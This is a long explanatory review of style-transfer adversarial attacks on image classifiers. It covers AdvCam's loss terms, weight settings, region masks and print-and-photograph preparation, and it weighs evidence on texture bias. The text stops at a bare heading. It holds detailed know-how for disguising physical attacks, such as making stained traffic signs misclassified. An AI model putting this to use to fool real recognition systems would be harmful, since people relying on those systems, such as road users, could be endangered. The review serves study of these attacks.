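# Style-transfer adversarial attacks on vision models and the automatic choice of the style image

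## Adversarial examples and the separation of style from content

A style-transfer adversarial attack gives an image or a physical object the colours and textures of a chosen reference picture, so that an image-recognition model mislabels it while people still recognise it. In *Adversarial Camouflage*, Duan, Ma and colleagues (2020) altered the surface of a stop sign so that it seemed to have the stains, snow or discoloured paint common on roadside signs. A driver would presumably still stop at it, but the classifier under attack labelled it as another object with high confidence. In a related test with a street sign, three different stain patterns all produced the label "barbershop".

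The attack combines two lines of research that developed separately, one on inputs that make neural networks fail and the other on repainting a photograph in the style of another picture.

### Small changes, and changes of any size

A classifier takes an image as a list of numbers, usually between 0 and 255, with three per pixel for red, green and blue. It outputs a probability for every label on a fixed list and predicts the label with the highest probability. The probabilities add up to one, and the list normally has no entry for "none of these", so the classifier must give even an odd-looking stop sign one of the listed labels.

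An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a model's output wrong. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) first reported the effect in deep networks in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They searched for the change that most increased the network's error and found that a hardly perceptible one was enough. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced a much faster method in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. It uses the gradient, which shows whether slightly raising each number in the image would raise or lower the model's error. The attacker changes every number by the same tiny amount in the direction that raises the error. For one photograph, the label changed even though no number moved by more than the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record.

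Goodfellow and colleagues argue that such small steps matter because networks behave in a largely linear way, so the effects of many small changes add up. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. Random changes to these numbers mostly cancel out, but changes that all push the output in the same direction can combine into a large effect.

Researchers usually cap the size of the change with a norm, a single number that measures the difference between the altered image and the original. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any one value in the image. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Raising one value by 100 makes both norms 100, but raising 10,000 values by 1 each gives an L2 norm of 100 and an L-infinity norm of 1. Duan and colleagues set an L-infinity cap of 16, on the 0-to-255 scale, for a conventional attack they used as a comparison,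 so that attack could change every pixel but could not move any value by more than 16.

Restyling exceeds any such cap, because even brown stains on a red sign change thousands of pixel values by large amounts. Attacks that drop the pixel norm are called "unrestricted". They are useful against physical objects, where the changes must be larger because a camera does not reliably capture very faint ones. Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) add in *SCOOTER* that unrestricted attacks get around the defences built for norm-bounded ones, chiefly adversarial training (training the model on attacked images) and methods that certify a model's answer within a given norm.

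When a cap keeps every pixel value in a photograph of a bird close to its original, it is safe to assume that the photograph still shows a bird and that nobody will notice the change. Without the cap, someone has to check both assumptions. Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018) faced the first problem in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, when they designed a contest in which attackers could submit any picture of a bird or a bicycle. Submissions had no pre-labelled original, so human judges had to supply the true class, and an attack counted only if the judges were unanimous. Fazlija and colleagues turn both assumptions into explicit conditions. Under their definition, an image qualifies as an unrestricted adversarial example only if people give it the same label as the original, the model does not, and people's ratings of how modified it looks stay within a set tolerance of their ratings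 for untouched images.

Pixel distance is a poor guide to what people notice. In *Towards Feature Space Adversarial Attack*, Xu, Tao and colleagues (2020) subtly changed the style of images. The resulting pixel distances were far larger than those of ordinary attacks, but they describe the pictures as natural and sometimes indistinguishable from the originals, which is a claim about human perception that no norm can confirm.

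### What the attacker wants and what the attacker knows

A targeted attack tries to make the model predict one particular wrong label, such as "barbershop". An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label and is much easier, as Duan and colleagues found when they ran both kinds on 2,000 images. The attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs on which the model makes the error the attacker wanted, so it is hard to interpret without knowing the kind of attack.

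An attack's success rate also depends on which images are counted. Fazlija and colleagues count only images that the model labelled correctly before the attack. Without this restriction, an untargeted "attack" that changes nothing would score 20% against a classifier that is right on 80% of ordinary photographs.

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's architecture and parameters and can compute gradients directly. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees at most the model's outputs. *Beyond Vulnerabilities*, a survey of the field by Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025), uses "grey-box" for cases in between, such as when the attacker knows the architecture but not the parameters.

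A black-box attacker has two main options, which can be combined. The first is to send inputs, called queries, to the model and read its answers. The number of queries is the usual measure of an attack's efficiency. The second is to compute the attack on a surrogate, a different model that the attacker controls, and hope that the result also fools the target. How often it does is the attack's transferability. Szegedy and colleagues had already found that the same perturbation could fool a second network trained on different data. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016) made this practical in *Transferability in Machine Learning*. They used 800 queries to train a surrogate, then used the surrogate to attack commercial classification systems from Amazon and Google, which misclassified 96.19% and 88.94% of the resulting inputs. Attacks still transfer to far larger models. In one example from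 *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026), GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 all described an altered photograph of a pizza in terms of elephants and their habitat.

### Style as a table of correlations

In *A Neural Algorithm of Artistic Style* (2015), Gatys, Ecker and Bethge introduced a method for applying the style of one picture to another. Most later work builds on this method, which they described in more detail in *Image Style Transfer Using Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016). They took VGG-19, a network trained to recognise objects, and used its internal activity to describe pictures.

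VGG-19 is a convolutional network, so each layer consists of filters that slide across the image. A filter responds strongly wherever the image contains a particular pattern, which may be an edge or a patch of colour in an early layer and is larger and more complex in deeper layers. One filter's responses across the image form a grid called a feature map, and the filter's place in the layer is called a channel. The early layers of VGG-19 have 64 channels and the deepest have 512.

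To find out what each layer retains, Gatys and colleagues tried to rebuild a photograph from that layer's feature maps alone. They began with random noise and adjusted it until its feature maps matched the photograph's. They recovered the photograph almost pixel for pixel from early layers, while deep layers gave them the objects and their arrangement but not the exact pixel values. They therefore treated deep-layer features as the content of an image. The content loss is the squared difference between the deep features of the new image and those of the original, called the content image.

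Style needs a description that leaves the arrangement out. Gatys and colleagues used the Gram matrix, a table with one row and one column for every channel in a layer. To fill in the entry for channels *i* and *j*, one multiplies their responses at each position *k* and adds up the products:

$$G_{ij} = \sum_k F_{ik} F_{jk}$$

The entry is large when the two channels respond strongly in the same places. *Exploring the Neural Algorithm of Artistic Style* (2016) describes it as a measure of how often two features appear together. If one channel responds to yellow and another to short curved strokes, a large entry for the pair means the picture has many short, curved, yellow strokes.

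For example, a layer might have two channels and an image only two positions, left and right. Channel 1 responds with 1 on the left and 2 on the right, and channel 2 responds with 0 and 1. To compare two channels, we multiply their responses at each position and add the results. Channel 1 with itself gives 1×1 + 2×2 = 5, channel 1 with channel 2 gives 1×0 + 2×1 = 2, and channel 2 with itself gives 0×0 + 1×1 = 1.

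| | Channel 1 | Channel 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Channel 1** | 5 | 2 |
| **Channel 2** | 2 | 1 |

Swapping the two halves of the image makes channel 1 respond with 2 and then 1, and channel 2 with 1 and then 0. The sums contain the same products in a different order, so the table stays the same. Shuffling thousands of positions in the feature maps of a real image would also leave it unchanged. The Gram matrix depends on which features occur together and how strongly, but not on where they occur.

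Li, Wang and colleagues (2017) proved in *Demystifying Neural Style Transfer* that matching Gram matrices is equivalent to minimising a standard statistical distance between two collections of feature responses, the maximum mean discrepancy with a second-order polynomial kernel. In this interpretation, an image is a collection of feature samples, one from each position, and copying a style means making one image's samples statistically similar to another's.

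The style description retains some of the image's layout. A filter in a deep layer responds to a large patch of the image, so the arrangement inside that patch enters the description through the filter's response. When Gatys and colleagues added deeper layers to the description, their reconstructions reproduced larger and more complex pieces of the source image. How much of a style image's structure ends up on the target therefore depends on the choice of layers.

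Style transfer optimises the pixels of a new image while the network's parameters stay fixed. The algorithm passes the style image through the network and stores its Gram matrices at five layers, from shallow to deep. It then passes the content image through and stores its features at one deep layer. The new image starts as random noise. At each step, the algorithm computes the new image's content loss and its style loss, which is the squared difference between its Gram matrices and the stored ones. It then computes the gradient of a weighted sum of the two losses with respect to every pixel and changes the pixels slightly to reduce that sum. This typically takes several hundred steps.

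The relative weighting of content and style strongly affects how much of the photograph survives. With a content-to-style ratio of 1 to 10,000, Gatys and colleagues got painterly texture with hardly any of the photograph left, and at 1 to 10 they got the photograph with only slight stylisation. They write that content and style "cannot be completely disentangled", since usually no image matches both perfectly. An attacker faces the same trade-off, because the more completely an image takes on a new style, the greater the risk that people will no longer recognise what it shows.

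### The faster version

A search that takes hundreds of rounds per image is slow. *Arbitrary Style Transfer in Real-time with Adaptive Instance Normalization* (Huang and Belongie, 2017) replaced it with a single pass and used a simpler summary of style, the mean and variance of each channel. Its operation, AdaIN, subtracts each channel's mean from the content image's feature maps and divides by the channel's standard deviation (the square root of the variance). It then multiplies by the style image's standard deviation for that channel and adds the style image's mean. A second network, the decoder, turns the adjusted feature maps back into a picture.

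Channel 1 from the worked example, with responses 1 and 2, has a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so the standardised responses are −1 and 1. If the same channel in the style image has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2, matching those statistics turns the responses into 3 and 7. The channel is now much more active, as it is in the style image, but the right-hand position still has the stronger response, which preserves the content image's layout.

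Means and variances are a cruder summary than a Gram matrix because they treat each channel alone. If channel 2 in the example instead responded with 1 on the left and 0 on the right, its mean and variance would stay the same, but its Gram entry with channel 1 would drop from 2 to 1. A layer with 512 channels has 1,024 means and variances, while its Gram matrix has 131,328 distinct entries. The drop in quality still seems modest. Huang and Belongie measured a style loss about equal to what the optimisation method reaches after 50 to 100 rounds, though they concede that their pictures are slightly worse in some cases.

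The faster method takes a reported 0.018 seconds to process an image 256 pixels across, compared with 14.17 seconds for the method of Gatys and colleagues. An attacker who automates the choice of style image may need to try a great many, and trying 1,000 on one photograph would take about 18 seconds instead of about four hours.

### Two scores for similarity

Papers on these attacks often use two automatic scores to measure how much an attacked image differs from the original. SSIM, introduced in *Image Quality Assessment* (Wang, Bovik and colleagues, 2004), compares the brightness, contrast and structure of two images in small windows. It ranges from −1 to 1, with higher scores meaning the images are more similar. LPIPS, introduced in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (Zhang, Isola and colleagues, 2018), passes both images through a recognition network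 and adds up the weighted squared differences between their normalised feature maps, so a lower score means they are more similar.

Zhang and colleagues tested such scores by showing people a small image patch with two distorted copies and asking which copy was closer to it. SSIM matched the human answers 63.1% of the time, no better than L2 distance at 63.2%. Distances between deep features matched them 67.0% to 68.9% of the time, depending on the network, without any tuning on human answers. Random guessing would match 50% of the time, and people agreed with one another only 73.9% of the time.

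## How a style image is turned into an attack

AdvCam (short for adversarial camouflage), a method by Duan and colleagues, is a good example because it stays close to the style transfer of Gatys and colleagues. It adds a term to the original sum of losses to push the classifier towards a wrong label. It also confines the changes to one region of the picture and prepares the result for printing and re-photographing.

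Before the computation starts, the attacker supplies a photograph of the target, marks the region to alter and picks a style image. For a targeted attack, the attacker also names the wrong label. AdvCam then searches for the image *x′* that minimises

$$L = (L_s + L_c + L_m) + \lambda L_{adv}$$

The terms in the bracket are the style loss, content loss and smoothness loss, which together camouflage the attack. The adversarial loss is outside the bracket and is multiplied by a strength parameter λ. These terms conflict, and the easiest way to understand their sum is to consider the picture that minimising each one alone would produce.

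### What each term does on its own

The style loss compares the Gram matrices of the style image *xˢ* with those of the attacked image *x′*, layer by layer:

$$L_s = \sum_{l} \lVert G(F_l(x^s)) - G(F_l(x')) \rVert_2^2$$

Here *F_l* stands for the feature maps at layer *l* of a feature extractor, which need not be the model under attack. Minimising this loss alone would cover the region with the colours and textures of the style image without preserving its original content, so a stain texture, for example, would replace the lettering on a sign.

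This is the only place where the style image enters the computation. Duan and colleagues write that they use all convolutional layers as style layers, but they also say that their experiments follow the layer choice of an earlier method for photorealistic style transfer. If they use all 16 convolutional layers of VGG-19, the attack reduces the style image to about 1.2 million numbers, and any two images with the same numbers would have the same effect on it.

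The content loss compares deep features of the attacked image with those of the original *x*:

$$L_c = \sum_{l} \lVert F_l(x) - F_l(x') \rVert_2^2$$

The content loss is already zero for the unaltered photograph, so minimizing it alone would leave the photograph unchanged. When added to the other terms, it limits how much they alter the photograph. Duan and colleagues treat it as optional when the region is small and has no specific content. A low content loss means only that a network's deep features have changed little, and doesn't guarantee that people still read the sign correctly.

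The smoothness loss adds up the differences between each pixel and its neighbours below and to the right:

$$L_m = \sum_{i,j} \sqrt{d_{ij}^2 + r_{ij}^2}$$

Here $d_{ij}$ is the difference between the attacked image's pixel in row *i* and column *j* and the pixel below it, and $r_{ij}$ is the difference between the same pixel and the one to its right. In a single row of pixels with the values 100, 120, 100, 120, the differences add up to 60. Rearranged as 100, 100, 120, 120, the same values give only 20. On its own, the term would flatten the region to a single colour. Alongside the others, it favours broad patches over fine speckle. That helps with physical objects, since printers and cameras blend neighbouring pixels and fine speckle disappears in the process. Duan and colleagues found that it did little for stealthiness when the surface and the style image were already smooth, but they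 still recommend it for physical attacks. (Their printed formula subtracts neighbouring pixels of the original image, evidently by mistake. Gong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Stealthy Physical Masked Face Recognition Attack via Adversarial Style Optimization*, print the same kind of loss with the attacked image throughout, as above.)

The adversarial loss depends on the goal:

$$L_{adv} = \begin{cases} -\log p_{y_{adv}}(x') & \text{targeted} \\ \log p_{y}(x') & \text{untargeted} \end{cases}$$

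The classifier gives the attacker's chosen label the probability $p_{y_{adv}}$ and the true label the probability $p_y$. Minimising the loss raises the probability of "barbershop" in a targeted attack, or lowers that of "street sign" in an untargeted one. Duan and colleagues print both expressions with the opposite sign, evidently by mistake, since minimising them as printed would have the opposite effect.

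Used alone, the adversarial loss would favour any pattern that changes the label, however odd it looked. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) describes a related failure in a system that repaints vehicles to hide them from detectors. When training optimised all the losses together, the image-editing network produced arbitrary content where the vehicle should have been. The detector gave that content a low vehicle score, which improved the adversarial loss even though the network had camouflaged nothing. Training the network to reproduce vehicles reliably before adding the adversarial loss solved the problem.

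### How strongly to push

If the classifier assigns the attacker's label a probability of 0.1%, the targeted loss, which uses the natural logarithm, is 6.9. At a probability of 90%, it is 0.1. With λ at 1,000, raising the probability from 0.1% to 90% reduces the weighted targeted loss by about 6,800, so the total loss falls as long as the camouflage losses rise by less than that. With λ at 10,000, the limit is about 68,000.

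Duan and colleagues vary only λ and hold the other weights constant. They start λ at 1,000 and raise it by 1,000 at a time until the attack succeeds or λ reaches 10,000. They chose this range because attacks within it were both strong and stealthy in their experiments. A photograph that is easy to attack therefore keeps more of its camouflage than a difficult one. The procedure needs no human judgement, but it can require trying ten settings for every combination of photograph, region and style image.

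The weights do not carry over to other systems, because they depend on how each system scales its losses. *STAR* (Luo, Wang and colleagues) minimises a similar sum, with weights of 100 on content, 1,000 on style, 5 on smoothness, 1,000 on the adversarial part and 5 on an extra term that protects the outlines of objects.

A badly chosen weight can ruin an attack. Gong and colleagues hide their attack in the pattern of a face mask so that a recognition system takes the wearer for someone else. They varied their weights one at a time and found that raising the weight on smoothness from 10 to 100 cut the attack success rate from 98.8% to 0.0%. The success rate fell in the same way when they raised the weight from 100 to 1,000 on a term that limits changes to pixel values. Structural similarity (SSIM) barely improved, rising from 0.913 to 0.922 in one case and 0.927 in the other.

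### Where the changes may go

The attacker's chosen region takes the form of a mask *M*, a grid with a 1 at every pixel that may change and a 0 everywhere else. After each step, AdvCam puts the original pixels back outside the region:

$$x' \leftarrow M \odot x' + (1 - M) \odot x$$

The symbol ⊙ denotes entry-by-entry multiplication of the two grids. The rest of the photograph stays unchanged, however large the changes inside the region are.

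The region can lie outside the object. In one example, Duan and colleagues altered only a price tag in a picture of a revolver, and a VGG-19 classifier labelled the picture "toilet tissue". In another, they restyled the posters on a wall behind a parked minivan, and the classifier labelled that picture "traffic light". A classifier assigns one label to the whole picture, so the background can change the label. These attacks leave the object untouched, but they work only if the camera also captures the altered background.

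### Preparing for the camera

An image file reaches a classifier exactly as the attacker left it, whereas a printed pattern reaches it at some angle and distance, in some light and against some background. AdvCam simulates these conditions while it is still computing the attack:

$$\min_{x'} \Big( (L_s + L_c + L_m) + \max_{T}\ \lambda L_{adv}(o + T(x')) \Big)$$

The transformation *T* rotates and resizes the image and shifts its colours to simulate changes in lighting. The transformed image then goes onto a randomly chosen background, *o*.

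Duan and colleagues adapted this from Expectation Over Transformation, a technique that minimises the average loss over many simulated views. Their formula instead minimises the loss on the worst view. If three views gave adversarial losses of 0.2, 0.5 and 4, the average would be about 1.6 and the maximum 4, so the next step would try to reduce the loss on the third view, where the attack is failing. Their text is less definite than the formula, describing *T* only as a random transformation, and it gives no ranges for the angles, sizes or colours.

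The transformations affect only the adversarial loss. AdvCam computes the three camouflage losses on the untransformed image, so no loss term measures whether a printed stain still looks like a stain from the side or in poor light.

Simulation helps only as far as it resembles the place where the attack will happen. In *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks via a Joint Multi-Objective and Multi-Model Optimization* (2026), researchers computed a vehicle camouflage in a driving simulator, printed it on film and wrapped it around a 1:18 scale model. The attack succeeded between 65.71% and 72.76% of the time, depending on the group of models it targeted. These rates were lower than in the simulator, and the researchers attributed the drop mainly to differences between the simulated and real scenes.

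### What the tests found

Duan and colleagues used two VGG-19 networks trained separately on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They computed each attack on one network and tested it on the other. This grey-box setting favours the attack, because two networks with the same architecture and training data are likely to share weaknesses, and because neural style transfer was developed on VGG-19. The tests do not show how well AdvCam transfers to a different kind of model.

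The largest experiment used 2,000 ImageNet photographs from 50 categories. It varied the attack strength, λ, from 1,000 to 10,000 and the attacked region from 40 by 40 pixels to 120 by 120, or from 3% to 29% of a 224 by 224 image. Raising λ increased the success rate by up to 20%, and enlarging the region increased it by up to 40%. Within these ranges, the size of the region therefore mattered more than λ. This is a drawback for the attacker because a larger region is presumably also easier to notice.

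There is much less evidence on position. Duan and colleagues tried several region shapes and positions on a photograph of a backpack, aiming for the label "tank", and on one of a poncho, aiming for "traffic light". Regions in the centre of the object and away from it both produced the target label with high confidence. These two photographs can show that an off-centre attack is possible, but they are too few to show that position makes no difference.

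They compared the camouflage losses by eye on three pictures, with λ at 2,000, starting with the style loss, then adding the content loss and finally the smoothness loss. The content loss visibly helped to preserve a traffic sign but made little difference to a table lamp, and smoothness improved all three pictures only slightly. They didn't measure these effects, so the comparison gives little evidence of how often the optional content and smoothness terms are worth including.

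A further test took 150 photographs from five categories and tried to make the model give each one a preset wrong label, for example "entertainment center" for a mailbox. AdvCam succeeded on 122 of them, or 81%. The conventional attack, with its cap of 16, succeeded on 132, and an openly visible adversarial patch on 101. AdvCam was therefore no stronger than the conventional attack on digital images, but it should have an advantage where small changes do not survive. People then compared how natural the successful images looked.

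The physical tests look at exactly that case. Duan and colleagues photographed the target with a Google Pixel 2 phone, computed the attack on the photograph and printed the pattern on A3 or A4 paper. They placed it on or in front of the target and took 20 photos from various angles and distances. There were three scenarios:

- a print in a wood texture, blended into a tree, that the classifier took for a street sign;
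- a Pikachu logo on a jersey, which changed the label from "jersey" to "Irish terrier";
- the stained street sign that the classifier took for a "barbershop".

For comparison, they ran the conventional attack with caps of 16, 32, 64 and 128. It worked on the tree only at 128, where the pattern was conspicuous, and failed on the jersey at every cap. This supports their claim that physical attacks need large changes and that style can disguise them.

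It is unclear how reliably AdvCam works outdoors. Duan and colleagues define a physical success rate, but they report example photographs with their labels and give no overall percentage. Even if the attack succeeded in all of 20 independent photos, we could conclude with 95% confidence only that its true success rate is above about 86%. Photos of one object in one place are not independent, so they would be weaker evidence.

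Moving vehicles pose a harder test than still photographs. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), Wang, Xie and colleagues tried published attacks that hide signs from detectors on four commercial car models. Of 30 combinations of sign, attack, surrogate and car, 28 had no effect. The overall success rate was 6.67%, against an average of 51.6% in the original papers. The researchers suspect this is partly because the cars' systems store a detected sign until the car has passed it. An attack that hides a sign 90% of the time at each of 20 independent moments would keep it hidden at all 20 only 12% of the time. They did not test AdvCam, which makes a classifier mislabel a sign rather than hiding it, so their figures cannot be applied directly to it. Still, 20 phone photos are weak evidence of how an attack would work on a car on the road, and *Physical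 Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (2022), a survey of the field, describes AdvCam and similar methods as limited to static scenes.

### What the attacker still has to decide

AdvCam sets the pixels automatically and finds the attack strength through the stepwise search, but the attacker chooses almost everything that determines what the picture will look like. Duan and colleagues acknowledge that the attacker must "manually specify the attack region and target style", and they propose to automate both with semantic segmentation, which assigns every pixel in an image to a kind of object.

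Segmentation is well suited to choosing the region, since it would return the outline of the stop sign. It is much less obvious how segmentation would supply the style. Knowing which pixels belong to a stop sign is not enough to determine whether rust, snow or faded paint would look most natural there, let alone which would fool the classifier at the lowest strength.

Duan and colleagues ran two of their experiments without choosing a style by hand. In the test on 2,000 photographs, they picked both the style and the location of the region at random, and they warn that this may have made the attacks less well camouflaged and less successful. In the test on 150 photographs, they marked the object by hand but used a random second photograph from the same category as the style image, so they gave one mailbox the look of another, for example. AdvCam can evidently run with a crude automatic rule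 for choosing the style image. But Duan and colleagues do not compare different rules or break the results down by style image, so their experiments do not show how much a better choice would help.

AdvCam's lack of a rule for choosing the style image has also made it hard to use as a benchmark. In *Adversarial Wear and Tear*, Irshad, Lee and colleagues (2025) left AdvCam out of their comparison of physical attacks on traffic signs because it is tied to VGG-19 and needs a style image for each target "without a clear selection protocol". The results would have depended on how well they chose those images.

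### Three ways to organise the attack

AdvCam optimises one image directly, so each new photograph or style image needs a new search. Trying 1,000 style images at up to ten strengths each could take 10,000 optimisations for a single photograph. The advantages are that the attacker can change every pixel in the region and needs no training data. The design is still in use, for example by Luo and colleagues, who take their style images from a set of ten artworks they selected themselves.

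A second design trains a generator, a network that produces the attack in one pass. The losses are much the same, but training adjusts the network's parameters rather than the pixels directly. Gong and colleagues start from a copy of an ordinary style-transfer network and train it on a face-recognition loss together with style, content and smoothness losses. A further term keeps its output close to what the ordinary network would have produced. Most of the computation now happens during training, which is worthwhile if the attacker wants many outputs. A generator may also produce similar results for different inputs. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* reports that, without the style loss, its network tended to give every vehicle a similar look, often with unnatural colours or textures.

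Irshad and colleagues combine a generator with a search. They first trained a network to add cracks, fading and dirt to traffic signs, using 2,272 pictures of damaged signs and 2,257 of undamaged ones. This training did not involve an attack. A short list of numbers, the style code, controls the kind of damage the network adds. The attack keeps the network fixed and varies the code. It tries 30 candidates at each of up to 15 strengths, or at most 450 images per sign, keeps the one that most lowers the classifier's confidence and stops at the first wrong label. The attacker needs only the classifier's scores, not its gradients. The search uses no single style image, but the training pictures limit it to styles that resemble damaged signs.

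The remaining design stylises first and perturbs afterwards. Cao, Xiao and colleagues (2022) use it against video classifiers in *StyleFool*. They choose a style image, restyle the whole video with no adversarial loss, and then search for the extra changes that produce the wrong label. They argue that AdvCam's single summed loss is hard to extend to video because style transfer and the attack need very different step sizes and numbers of rounds. A fixed region is also a problem because the actor moves through it.

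Separating the stages also suits a black-box attacker, who has no gradients from the target model to put into a joint loss. Restyling uses no queries, so the attacker needs them only for the final search. The drawback is that the style loss no longer shapes the changes made in that search, so the attack depends more on the choice of style image. Restyling alone can be enough to fool a model. In half of their untargeted attacks, Cao and colleagues needed no search because the restyled video already fooled the classifier. When Luo and colleagues removed the adversarial loss from their own attack, most of the images still fooled the model, though they report the success rate as 71% in their text and 85% in their table.

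## Why a change of style can change the predicted label

A restyled image can fool a classifier for two reasons. The new texture may itself mislead the model, or an ordinary adversarial perturbation may mislead it while the style only disguises the perturbation. Papers on these attacks often do not distinguish the two. Duan and colleagues present AdvCam as a way to hide an attack, and *StyLess* (Liang and Xiao, 2023) describes it the same way when reviewing earlier work. But nothing in AdvCam's sum of losses prevents the stains it adds from causing some of the errors.

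The best way to choose a style image depends on whether the style itself changes the predicted label or only disguises the adversarial perturbation. If the style changes the label, some style images will fool the model far more often than others, and the attacker should look for those. If it only disguises the perturbation, the attacker can pick whichever image looks most natural and rely on the adversarial loss to change the label.

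### Switching the adversarial loss off

One can separate the effect of restyling from that of the adversarial perturbation by removing the adversarial loss, keeping the same photographs and style images, and counting how often the model still errs. If an attack succeeds on 90 of 100 images with the adversarial loss and on 60 without it, restyling alone is enough for about 60 images, and the other 30 need the perturbation.

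By this test, style was a cause of the changed labels in the attacks by Cao and colleagues and by Luo and colleagues, since both fooled models by restyling alone. How much style contributes to AdvCam's success is unknown, because Duan and colleagues report no results for attack strengths below 1,000, and so none for restyling alone (a strength of zero).

Two groups ran essentially the same test while studying something else. In *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Arbitrary Style Transfer*, Ge, Liu and colleagues (2023) restyled a standard set of 1,000 photographs in random styles with no adversarial loss. The mean accuracy of six classifiers fell from 91.45% to 30.52%. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) used AdaIN to restyle all of ImageNet after randomly chosen paintings. The top five predictions of ResNet-50,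 a widely used convolutional network, included the right label for 92.9% of the ordinary photographs but only 16.4% of the restyled ones.

These are large effects, but an error on a restyled image counts as a successful attack only if people still recognise the subject, and neither figure includes that check. Style-transfer networks also blur and distort pictures slightly, whatever the style. Restyling each photograph with its own style would show how many errors come from that processing alone. Both figures also concern untargeted errors, and a random painting can make a model mislabel a cat without pushing it towards any particular label.

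### The argument from texture

The usual explanation of why style can be a cause has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Classifiers lean on texture when they choose a label.
2. Style transfer replaces an image's texture and leaves its shapes roughly in place.
3. Style transfer therefore moves the prediction.

Even if both premises hold, the label may not change, because the model can still use the shapes in the image. The new texture must outweigh them. It can do so by removing evidence for the true label or by adding evidence for a different one, as a targeted attack requires.

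According to Geirhos and colleagues, Gatys and colleagues found in 2015 that a simple linear classifier could name objects from a network's Gram matrices almost as accurately as the full network could. This gives the first premise some support, since the matrices that the style loss changes contain nearly everything the network needs to name the object.

Geirhos and colleagues tested the premise by making images in which shape and texture disagreed. They started with 160 photographs of objects on a white background, ten for each of 16 categories such as cat, clock and truck. They also took 48 texture images, three per category, which showed things like elephant skin or many bottles side by side. All four networks in the study classified every source image correctly. The researchers then used the original style-transfer method of Gatys and colleagues to give the objects these textures, which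 produced 1,280 images. In the best-known example, a cat has the skin of an elephant, and ResNet-50 labelled it an Indian elephant with a probability of 63.9%.

People saw each image for 300 milliseconds, then a burst of visual noise, and then clicked on one of the 16 categories. The instructions mentioned neither shape nor texture. Of the answers that matched either the shape or the texture, 95.9% matched the shape for people, compared with 22.1% for ResNet-50, 17.2% for VGG-16, 31.2% for GoogLeNet and 42.9% for AlexNet.

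The same study also tested BagNets, variants of ResNet-50 that can examine only small patches of an image and so have little access to overall shape. Restyling hurt them more than it hurt ResNet-50, as expected if it works by overwriting local detail. On the repainted ImageNet, ResNet-50 kept about 18% of its original top-five accuracy. A BagNet with patches 33 pixels wide kept 5%, and one with patches 9 pixels wide kept 2%.

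### Doubts about the original experiment

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) dispute the first premise in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, making three criticisms of the experiment's design. The "texture" in the mixed images also included colours and pieces of outline. It filled the background as well as the object, so it took up more of the picture than the shape did. People answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have nudged them towards shape.

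The second complaint has experimental support. In the appendix to *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025), removing the background texture from the test images raised models' preference for shape about as much as training on stylised images did, without any change to the models. Restyling only the object, as AdvCam often does, should therefore have a weaker effect than restyling the whole picture.

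Burgert and colleagues weakened one kind of cue at a time, instead of putting cues in conflict, and measured how much accuracy remained. They disrupted shape by cutting each photograph into a grid and shuffling the pieces, with a 3-by-3 grid for overall shape and a 6-by-6 grid for local shape. They smoothed away texture with a filter that preserves edges. They used 800 photographs and 20 human participants. The table gives the percentage of the original accuracy that remained.

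| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| ConvNeXtV2 (newer convolutional network) | 94.9 | 64.7 | 92.5 | 96.9 |
| ViT (transformer) | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 | 97.7 |
| CLIP ViT (transformer trained on images with captions) | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

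They conclude that convolutional networks depend mainly on local shape and that better training reduces this dependence. However, by their own measurements, the smoothing filter left about 52% of the texture in an image, while the 6-by-6 shuffle left only about 18% of the shape. Removing so much more shape than texture was bound to make local shape look more important.

Their test also differs from an attack because it removed texture, whereas a style-transfer attack substitutes a false texture. A network might classify an animal correctly when its fur is smoothed and still be misled when the fur is replaced with elephant skin. Burgert and colleagues themselves distinguish between the cues a model relies on and those it prefers when cues conflict, and an attacker exploits that conflict.

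Their first complaint suggests a way to repair the argument. If style transfer also copies colours and pieces of outline, it overwrites local shape along with texture. The first premise can be weakened to say that classifiers rely on local detail. Their results support this weaker premise, and the conclusion still follows. They also found that classifiers of aerial and satellite images lost substantial accuracy when texture was smoothed, so the original premise may be true for those classifiers.

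In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) object that the original test's scoring ignores answers that match neither the shape nor the texture. A model that names the shape 8% of the time and the texture 2% gets the same score as one that names the shape 80% of the time and the texture 20%. When they let convolutional networks choose from the full list of labels, the networks named the shape in only 4% of cases and the texture in 21%, so roughly three-quarters of the answers matched neither.

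Giving a cat the texture of elephant skin will often stop a network from labelling it "cat", but it doesn't reliably produce the label "elephant", which is a serious limitation for targeted attacks. This is partly because the copied textures are unclear. In a study with 88 participants, Kim and colleagues measured how far people agreed on what the shapes and textures showed, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For the original test images, agreement was 0.73 on shape and 0.29 on texture. With cleaner images and a score based on the full list of labels, ResNet-50's preference for texture was 0.49, which amounts to no preference, compared with 0.77 on the original test.

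### Whether current models still lean on texture

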